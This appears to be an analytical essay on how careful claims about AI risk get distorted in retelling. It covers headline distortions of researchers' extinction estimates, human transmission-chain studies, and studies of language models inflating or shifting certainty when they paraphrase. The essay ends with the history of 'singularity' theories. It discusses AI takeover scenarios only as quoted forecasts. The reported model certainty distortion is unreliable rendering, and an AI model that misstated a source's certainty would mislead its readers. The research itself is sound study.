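# How careful positions on advanced technology get flattened in movement and public discourse

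## What flattening is and who held the careful positions

Flattening happens when a position spreads and loses its conditions, its degree of confidence, its reasoning or the identity of those who hold it. Claims about advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence, are prone to flattening because many are probabilities for events that have never happened, and many apply only if something else happens first.

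A small case from 2023 shows the process. Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend). That spring he gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, which Fortune (2023) quoted. "Maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom", he said, "shortly after you have A.I. systems that are human-level". TechRadar's headline was "Will AI spell doom for humanity? One of ChatGPT's creators thinks there's a 50% chance". The article quoted his whole sentence further down, but the headline omits both "maybe" and any mention of human-level AI. A reader who saw only the headline would take his estimate as the overall odds of doom, when it applied only to a world that already has human-level AI.

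The condition missing from the headline changes the estimate. The summary of *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, gives Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If those are dates for human-level AI, his figures put the chance of doom at 7 or 8% by 2030 and about 20% (0.40 × 0.50) by 2040. This is rough, since the interviews were separate and the dates may be for a more powerful system than the one he had in mind on Bankless.

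Christiano's 50% chance of "doom" evidently covered more than an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, since he put the chance of that at 10 to 20% in the same Bankless interview. He later listed his guesses separately: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in those ten years. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he had made the list largely because people had misread figures he gave on a podcast.

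His 46% is for roughly what people in the field mean by existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers easily drop the second half of that definition. In The Irish Times' *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, a sympathetic writer explained "existential catastrophe" as "everyone dead". The mathematician Timothy Gowers also narrowed the term, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) he told readers that he would use "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI, so they can correct for it.

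"Human-level" AI roughly means artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some writers define it by jobs instead. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* defines it as outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people. The written introduction to Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) describes it as systems that could beat all humans at every cognitive task.

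### Four kinds of loss

Sorting the losses into conditions, confidence, reasoning and holder is a tool for analysis. The list isn't based on an established theory, and a single missing word can belong under two of the headings.

Two posts from September 2026, and the coverage of them, contain nearly every kind of flattening. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quoted him as writing that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The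 probability is therefore Hubinger's and covers the period to 2036, while Coxon's post gave 2030 as a date by which AI could kill everyone.

Within days the two claims had merged. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, an article on a minor news site, credited Coxon with a percentage he had not given and attached it to a date Hubinger had not given, although the text below the headline gets the attribution right. The merged claim is stronger than either original because it compresses ten years of risk into about four. It reappeared in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column on whether to bother with a pension, with no names in the headline. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, instead gave Coxon Hubinger's ten years and wrongly called him a safety researcher.

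The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) went further and called the figure "Anthropic's admission". This is partly excusable, because Hubinger holds a senior post and had written that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. But he presented the number as his personal estimate, and an official company estimate would be much bigger news.

Changes to single words tend to remove the uncertainty from a claim. In Chen's headline, "could kill" has become "kills". Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, but Chen's version, also in quotation marks, is "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which reads as a settled state of affairs. Even Maxwell's generally careful article has "10%" in the headline where Hubinger had "more than 10%", which turns a lower bound into an estimate. Davila Montenegro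 (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects most to the date. He argues that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is a separate claim from predicting that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will eliminate humanity by then, and that each step requires its own argument.

Retellings can add conditions as well as drop them. The summary at the top of Maxwell's article adds the condition "without proper safeguards" to the 10% chance, but the post she reproduces has no such condition. This makes the claim milder than what Hubinger wrote, but no more faithful to it than a retelling that drops a condition.

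Missing reasoning is the hardest loss to spot, because everything left on the page may be true. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noticed it at the time and wrote that Coxon's argument was "more specific than the summary suggests". On her account, he argued that the labs' safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not that it is fake. He also argued that researchers inside the labs see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. A reader can check and dispute each of those steps, but can do little with the bare prediction except believe it or not.

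### What does not count as flattening

Short coverage can preserve a careful position, so lack of space does not explain what went wrong elsewhere. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) is only two words longer than Chen's, yet it keeps the lower bound and the "could", attributes the claim to the right person, and omits only the decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also includes the decade. The AFP report in The New Indian Express, *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), attributes each man's claim to him.

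A blunt summary is also fair when the view is blunt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, an introduction to an interview with Soares, accurately calls it "unequivocal". The title does begin with "If", though, so a retelling that left out the condition would still be wrong. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" as a result of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026) ran this under a headline about a "50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity", and readers learn only from the text that he was not claiming precision. The headline looks much like TechRadar's of 2023 but is far closer to its source, because Irving's 50% was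 not conditional on human-level AI arriving first.

Critics can be rude without misrepresenting the people they criticize. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that people who work in AI have mostly predicted wrongly and that their work in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. The forecasters may think this mistaken, but it is an objection to their authority that does not depend on misreporting their forecasts.

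People also change their minds, so two statements by the same person can differ without anyone having flattened either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and MIRI (2024) says openly that its original purpose was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its three founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky, one of them, decided that he had been "completely wrong" about this, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. A critic can accurately quote the original aim as the aim of 2000, but presenting it as MIRI's current view flattens the institute's position. Christiano has also become more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near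 term".

Three questions can test a complaint of caricature: what the source said at the time, whether its author would accept the paraphrase, and whether the difference changes what a reader would conclude or do. The second is the weakest test, because authors have reasons to disown a sentence that has become embarrassing, so their word needs checking against the record. The third rules out pedantic complaints. Writing "10%" for "more than 10%" is a real change, but few readers would act differently because of it. The change in the pension column matters more. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would come to about 4% by 2030, but the column's subheading puts the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at "almost 90 per cent". The column is obviously half a joke, but a reader who took the figure seriously would put the near-term risk at more than twice that 4%.

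### Who held these positions

The habit of marking a guess as a guess is older than any of the groups that now argue about AI. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He thought conjectures were useful, and harmless "provided it is made clear which are proved facts and which are conjectures". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, repeats this passage.

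Three communities later took up the subject. Transhumanists hold that people may use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities, and should be free to do so. Singularitarians expect smarter-than-human intelligence and think people should act to make the result good. AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from doing harm, and alignment is a large part of their work.

The transhumanists organised first. In the late 1980s the British philosopher Max More created Extropianism, which *Timeline of transhumanism* describes as a "hyper-optimistic" philosophy aimed at overcoming every limit, above all mortality. The Extropy Institute followed in the 1990s. In February 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom announced the new World Transhumanist Association on the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom (1998) wrote in *Announcement* that the association aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream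 academic discipline".

Two months later, in *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) told the list that a one-sentence definition would be handy in conversation, and offered one: that "we can and should use technology" to get past the limits of our biology and remake the human condition. So some of the compressing began with people who held the careful positions, for ordinary practical reasons. The longer version has qualifications that the sentence lacks. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence and similar technologies merit serious attention even if they are unlikely to arrive soon, and that transhumanism does not depend on their being feasible.

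The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, was the singularitarians' organisation. From about 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking. In 2009 Yudkowsky launched the discussion site LessWrong, which became those communities' main meeting place. ("Singularity" has several meanings, and LessWrong mostly uses it for an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which machines that can improve machine intelligence produce ever more capable successors.) The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was founded in 2014.

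AI safety has since grown well beyond these circles. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write an influential paper on it in 2016. By 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and set up an institute to bring in other mathematicians. Gowers joined its advisory panel, and was careful to say this was because he did not know how worried he should be.

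Membership overlapped a good deal. Bostrom went from the Extropians' list to academic work on existential risk, and Yudkowsky was central to both the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. Ideas carried over too. In its 2024 update, MIRI calls for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, yet says in the footnotes that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. It also says there that Yudkowsky and Soares would like cognitively enhanced humans to work out alignment, which is a transhumanist plan.

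The disagreements were just as large. In 2000 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, wanted to speed up the AI development it now wants governments to stop. In early 2023 Yudkowsky told the hosts of Bankless that it was almost certainly too late to solve alignment in time, and the economist Robin Hanson later told them that catastrophe was possible but not probable. Christiano, their third guest, expected a more gradual transformation than Yudkowsky did. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed estimates of AI risk by people who take it seriously, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to above 90% for Yudkowsky. It gave Christiano's estimate as 10 to 20%, two months before TechRadar's headline gave it as 50%. MIRI's own staff also disagreed on dates. In a poll that most of its researchers answered in the autumn of 2023, the median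 forecast for AGI was nine years away, and one researcher's was 52 years away.

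## What happens to a hedged claim when it is retold

A hedge is a word or phrase that limits how certain a claim is, such as "may" or "in these tests". TechRadar's headline dropped Christiano's "maybe" in a single retelling, but one headline can't show how often that happens, or whether a claim keeps changing as more people retell it. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant passes their own version of a message to the next. Frederic Bartlett, whose book on remembering came out in 1932, pioneered the method. His British participants retold a Native American story and gradually changed it to fit their own cultural expectations.

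### Chains of people

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used the method to study news about a risk. They ran 15 chains on triclosan, an antibacterial agent with disputed side effects. The first person in each chain read six media articles that together covered the benefits and suspected harms, then discussed triclosan with a second person, with no script or time limit. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on. The chains had 7 to 12 members because some people didn't turn up, and the analysis covers the first ten positions.

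The researchers identified 61 units of information in the conversations, such as a claim about cancer in mice, and followed each one down the chain. In a chain they present as typical, the first person mentioned 30 units. The second person repeated 13 of these, and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven units of their own, two of which lasted to the end. The chains also drifted apart, with one ending up focused on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding. Between the first people in any two chains, an average of 53% of the units in one message were missing from the other. By the tenth person, this had risen to 87%.

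Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24% as many negative statements remained at the tenth place as at the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. They describe a message's effect on a listener with a simple equation:

new perceived risk = old perceived risk + s × (σ − old perceived risk)

In the data, listeners moved about 45% of the way from their own risk rating towards the message's slant, measured as the negative share of its positive and negative statements. Someone who rates the risk at 0.40 and hears a message that is 80% negative therefore ends up at 0.40 + 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.58. That person then tends to pass on a message slanted towards their own view, although this second link was fairly weak (a correlation of 0.25). Together the two links explain how a sense of danger, or of safety,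 can spread further than the facts behind it. In the researchers' simulations, messages became strongly alarming or strongly reassuring after 50 retellings, depending mostly on which way people leaned at the start.

One weakness is that the "before" question asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general, because hardly anyone had heard of triclosan. Some of the measured change in perceived risk may be due to the difference between the two questions.

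Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, asked whether the effect is worse for dreaded risks, which people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Seven of their chains passed on written messages about nuclear energy, which people dread, and seven about food additives, which they dread less. The first person in each chain read a text of about 1,500 words containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Each chain was eight people long but split into two branches after the fifth person, so the study had 154 participants (14 × 5 before the split and 14 × 3 × 2 after it).

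Messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall than those about food additives (74% of statements against 65%). They also became significantly more negative along the chain, while messages about food additives did not. Jagiello and Hills conclude that messages about dreaded topics turn negative faster. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their direct test for a difference between the two trends was not significant (p = 0.62). People who rated their own knowledge of the topic highly passed on messages that were less negative and changed their minds less.

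The split tested whether reintroducing the balanced text helps. In one branch, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the fifth person's message, while in the other they read only the message. Reading the articles cut distortion from 61% to 20% but did not restore the balance. On nuclear energy, messages from people who had read the articles were still significantly more negative than those at the start of the chain, and did not differ significantly from those in the other branch. Each comparison had only seven messages on a side, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

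Human extinction caused by AI fits the definition of a dreaded risk almost perfectly. If the result applies here, having people reread the original statement would correct their wording more than it would change how alarming their version is.

### From paper to press release to news

The first retelling of a scientific finding is often a press release from the researchers' own university. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and 668 resulting news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For causal claims, they used a seven-level scale on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" ranks above a statement that wine and cancer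 are associated and below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

About a third of the press releases overstated a causal claim, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper, and 36% of those on animal or cell studies overstated how far the results applied to humans. News stories mostly followed the release. Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the work with releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019). They found the same pattern for causal claims and animal studies, but not for advice.

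| Share of news stories with exaggeration | Sumner and colleagues: release exaggerated | Sumner and colleagues: release not exaggerated | Bratton and colleagues: release exaggerated | Bratton and colleagues: release not exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

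The failure on advice may be due more to how exaggeration was defined than to what journalists did. Bratton and colleagues give the example of a paper linking chocolate to a lower risk of disease. A journalist who added a warning not to eat too much chocolate would count as exaggerating, because the paper gave no such advice.

These are only associations, and some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. Shortly before publication, they suggested edits to randomly chosen releases. Some edits matched the strength of the causal claims to the evidence, and others added a caveat, such as that an observational study can't show cause and effect. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers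 had set out to edit the claims and 52% when they had not. The effect is small, but the trial was unlikely to find a large one because many of the unedited releases were already cautious and the press offices turned down 45 of the 111 caveats and similar statements that the researchers proposed. When the researchers instead compared releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60% and 32%, though that comparison is no longer randomised.

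There is little evidence that cautious press releases get less coverage. In the trial, 55% of releases made the news both when the researchers had tried to tone down the claims and when they had not. It is less clear whether exaggeration slightly increases coverage. In all three of Sumner and colleagues' categories, exaggerated releases got more coverage by about seven percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues also found no significant increase, but they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

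Press offices may also respond to criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases overstating a correlation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues published their results. The margins of error overlap, so the fall could be due to chance.

### Journalists also make claims weaker

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, found that news reports were on average less certain than the abstracts of the papers they covered. They matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with the corresponding sentences in the news and used a trained classifier to score the certainty of each. Part of the difference arose because journalists tend to approximate numbers, for example by writing "roughly", which lowers the measured certainty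 without casting doubt on the finding. The method also matched sentences by shared words, which probably favours reports that stay close to the original.

Their work also shows why counting hedges is a poor way to measure caution. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated only moderately with readers' judgments of its certainty (0.55). The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no words from the standard list of hedges, but it expresses considerable doubt.

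Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, looked beyond the abstract, using 1.1 million pairs of sentences from papers and news. Journalists again played down findings from abstracts, but they overstated findings from limitations sections. This makes sense if scientists put their boldest wording in the abstract and their doubts near the end, as many do. Sentences in a limitations section are heavily qualified, so a careless paraphrase can drop more qualifications. Wright and colleagues caution that scientists may simply write differently in different parts of a paper.

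Retelling a finding can make it sound more certain or less certain. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked people with a degree in the relevant field to rate the certainty of 800 findings and their retellings in news stories or tweets on a four-level scale. The level changed in 60% of pairs. It rose in about 33%, so it fell in about 27%. Tweets were no more likely than news stories to raise certainty, but 67% of tweets made the finding more general than the paper did, compared with 43% of news stories.

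Computer science, the field closest to AI research, had the most increases in certainty of the four fields in the study, at 43.5%. This would be worrying if the figure were reliable, but the raters agreed less about certainty in computer science than in any other field, with a kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the apparent changes are probably disagreements about how certain a sentence sounds.

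### Chains of language models

Language models now do some of this retelling, and researchers can run them through much longer chains than volunteers would tolerate. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. They told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent, passed the result to a fresh copy with the same instruction, and continued for 100 steps. They repeated the whole chain 100 times.

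Of the 26 marked facts and phrases in the article, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities survived relatively well. Percentages and quotations were mostly gone within three steps, and half of the hedges were gone after one. By the end, the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Asking the model to rewrite the final message for a human reader restored almost none of what was lost.

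Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about hedges. The article contained only two hedges, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns". The instruction also asked for the important parts, so a model that dropped the rest was following the instruction. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the result as certainty inflation, but losing a hedge inflates certainty only if the claim it qualified survives. The claims they tracked had the same one-step half-life as the hedges, so some hedges probably disappeared along with the claims they qualified.

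Another of their experiments is closer to the case where a retelling drops who holds a view. The source text described three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data, using phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes", and said that each approach involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three perspectives survived on average, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned a trade-off. The model tended to replace views that people hold with a list of "pillars" or "principles". It rarely favoured one perspective, but a reader of the final text would have struggled to tell that anyone disagreed.

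Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty directly and gave the models a task that should leave it alone. They asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. They also asked for versions of the scientific sentences in the style of The New York Times, and for versions of the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1, the change for an original text x_o and a model's version x_M is:

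δ(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source.

Nobody can measure c(x) directly from a text, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts without being told which was the original. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the two judgments disagreed about the direction. In a check with 129 people and 240 pairs, the model's judgments correlated better with the human consensus than the average person's did (0.47 against 0.34).

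The researchers compared texts directly because older classifiers, which score each text separately, gave nearly everything a high score and missed changes that the researchers had made on purpose. This gives some reason to doubt the news findings of Pei and Jurgens and of Wright and colleagues, who used such classifiers.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
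|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The first four columns of figures show certainty distortion. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced on scientific sentences, and Llama lowered the certainty of radiology findings more often than it raised it.

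The 75% distortion rate includes slight changes that many readers would not notice. By the same measure, news sentences written by humans about the scientific findings had a rate of 23.9%. Distortion rates also depend heavily on the method. Wührl and colleagues took their pairs from the same collection and got 60%, but their sample included tweets, and their raters scored each text separately instead of comparing the two. Comparisons between models within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

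Bigger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the news-style rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but the full-size GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the nano version. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, average distortion in news-style rewriting fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the instructions largely removed the bias but left many individual errors.

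The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite. With radiology sentences, the change accumulated, and Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty, which may have given the models more to remove, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

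### Moderation and inflation at the same time

A result from Ghafouri and Ferrara seems to contradict this upward bias. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident, and ran 100 chains from each. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0 to 10 scale of assertiveness, and all of them ended close to 4.4. The hedged texts became more assertive and the assertive ones more hedged.

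Most of the conflict disappears when we compare how certain the original texts were. Belem and colleagues grouped their sentences by initial certainty. For four of the five models, between 50% and 75% of the least certain scientific sentences became more certain, while between 20% and 50% of the most certain ones became less so. So both teams found shifts in both directions, including tentative texts that became more certain.

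The measures also differ, since Belem and colleagues counted how many texts moved and Ghafouri and Ferrara measured how far they moved. If six of ten texts rise by one point, three fall by two points and one does not change, increases are twice as common as decreases, but the average stays the same.

Ghafouri and Ferrara found that very assertive texts moved further than very hedged ones (2.27 points against 1.70) and suggested that the model penalises overclaiming more heavily. Another possible explanation is that the assertive texts had further to go, since the meeting point of 4.4 is 2.8 points below the most assertive text and only 2.0 above the most hedged. But a simple pull towards the middle can't explain why Claude Haiku and Gemini made about 20% of already confident scientific sentences more confident. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested one model on one topic, so their 4.4 may not apply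 to other models or topics.

Both studies suggest that a tentative claim will probably sound firmer when it is retold. A blunt claim, such as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, might sound softer, which would also misrepresent its authors.

### How quickly qualifiers disappear

A little arithmetic shows why even fairly careful retelling can ruin a qualified claim. Take the three qualifiers on Hubinger's 10% (a personal view, a lower bound, the next decade) and suppose that each has a 0.8 chance of surviving any one retelling, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that n qualifiers all survive k retellings is then 0.8 raised to the power n × k. For three qualifiers this gives:

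- one retelling: 0.8³ = 0.51
- five retellings: 0.8¹⁵ = 0.035

If a claim has three qualifiers, and each person who retells it has an independent 80% chance of keeping each qualifier they received, about half of first-hand retellings would include all three. After five retellings, only about one in 28 would.

This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that each qualifier is kept or lost independently. Qualifiers in the same clause may survive or disappear together. If they always did, all three would survive five retellings 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The true figure is presumably between the two estimates.

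Assuming a constant rate of loss is the bigger problem. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, about 9 of the 26 items remained after 20 steps. A constant loss of roughly 5% per step would produce that figure, but it would leave only about 0.1 items after 100 steps, whereas the actual chains still had 8.8.

The average rate of loss probably falls mainly because some details are much more likely to survive retelling than others. Those least likely to survive disappear early, leaving mostly details like the city's name. The message also gets shorter, and a model picking out the important parts has less to cut from 50 words than from 195.

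Human chains also lose information quickly at first, but they keep losing it. In the triclosan experiment, the chance of a unit disappearing was high at the first two places and then settled at about 0.2 per step, the same rate as in the worked example. The original information kept disappearing, and participants' additions partly replaced it. Jagiello and Hills's written chains lost statements faster, at 35 to 37% per step. At 36%, three statements would all survive a single retelling only 26% of the time.

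The plateau in the machine chains offers little reassurance to anyone with a careful position, because hedges are not among the things that last. With a half-life of one step, each hedge has a 0.5 chance of surviving a retelling, so three hedges would all survive one retelling only one time in eight. The half-life is based on two phrases in one article, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for hedges in general.

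News about AI often spreads in a way that distorts claims less than a chain of retellings does. CBS News and several other outlets worked from Hubinger's own words, so each was one step from the source. Accuracy suffers when writers work from each other's headlines. Going back to the original should then help, as it did for the people who reread the articles on nuclear energy.

### How far this applies to claims about AI

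The messages in these chains were about triclosan, nuclear energy, food additives, libraries, sweeteners, data privacy, scientific findings and radiology. None was a forecast about AI or an argument for human enhancement, and the closest match is the computer science papers in the news studies. People may treat an argument from a movement they like or dislike quite differently from a fact about sweeteners. The triclosan results suggest they would, because people slanted that message towards their own opinion.

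The studies also mostly measure confidence, but many of the distortions in AI coverage come from dropping a claim's conditions. A retelling of Christiano's 50% estimate that leaves out the condition about human-level AI can sound as tentative as the original and still be wrong. Pei and Jurgens did include conditions as one of six aspects of certainty, but uncertain conditions were so rare in their data that their classifier could not recognise them well. The judge in Belem and colleagues' study was asked only which text stated the main finding with greater certainty, so it might have scored a missing condition as no change. A low rate of certainty distortion therefore would not show that conditional claims had kept their meaning.

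Forecasts may be especially vulnerable because they depend on percentages and dates. A forecast such as "more than 10% within the next decade" contains little else. When the library article was retold, fewer than a quarter of its percentages and only about 35% of its dates reached the end of the chain.

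## How one word, singularity, came to cover three theories

A claim can also change because it shares a name with other claims. Writers use "the singularity" for at least three theories. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in 1993 that our ability to predict the future breaks down once smarter-than-human intelligence exists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2005 that technology advances exponentially, and he predicted the singularity for 2045. Someone who hears only the word can't tell which theory the speaker believes.

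### Good's explosion and its proviso

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

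Good was more certain about some parts of his argument than others. He wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the machine existed, but thought it only "more probable than not" that anyone would build one in the twentieth century. He expected the machine to be worth far more to the world than the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose own worth was estimated at £100 billion or more. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

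"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", by I. J. Good, opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good later grew more pessimistic. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that in 1998 Good wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

Later writers often quote Good's sentence about the last invention without its proviso. Kurzweil does so in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The sentence ends with a full stop after "make" in the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) and on organism.earth's quotation page, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The cut is unmarked in all three.

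Barrat complains that people frequently omit the proviso from Good's sentence. He first quotes the sentence with an ellipsis himself, then restores the ending a few paragraphs later. A course page at Roanoke College quotes the shortened version and credits it to Barrat's book. It also quotes his remark that control "isn't a given", so students get the warning, but from Barrat rather than Good.

Good himself was the first to drop the proviso about docility. In the conclusions of the same paper, he repeated without it that the machine would be the last invention people need make. A writer who quotes that passage quotes him accurately. Ending the earlier sentence at "make" is worse, because it turns a conditional claim into a promise. In Chalmers's case the harm is small, since he lists the end of the human race among the possible dangers.

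### Vinge's limit on prediction

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good, including the proviso, but thought Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine that intelligent would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described its arrival as a point where "our models must be discarded".

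He also allowed that the singularity might never happen. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than a human brain, and hardware progress might stall before closing the gap.

Vinge speculated about some of what might follow the singularity. He named human extinction as one possibility and guessed that superhuman minds would communicate so closely that the boundaries between them would blur.

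Vinge's essay contains early forms of all three theories. He begins with accelerating technological progress, borrows Good's runaway process and adds the limit on prediction. According to Chalmers, Vinge introduced the term in 1983 and this essay made it more widely known. So a reader could pick up a merged theory from one of the main texts that popularised the word.

### Kurzweil's date

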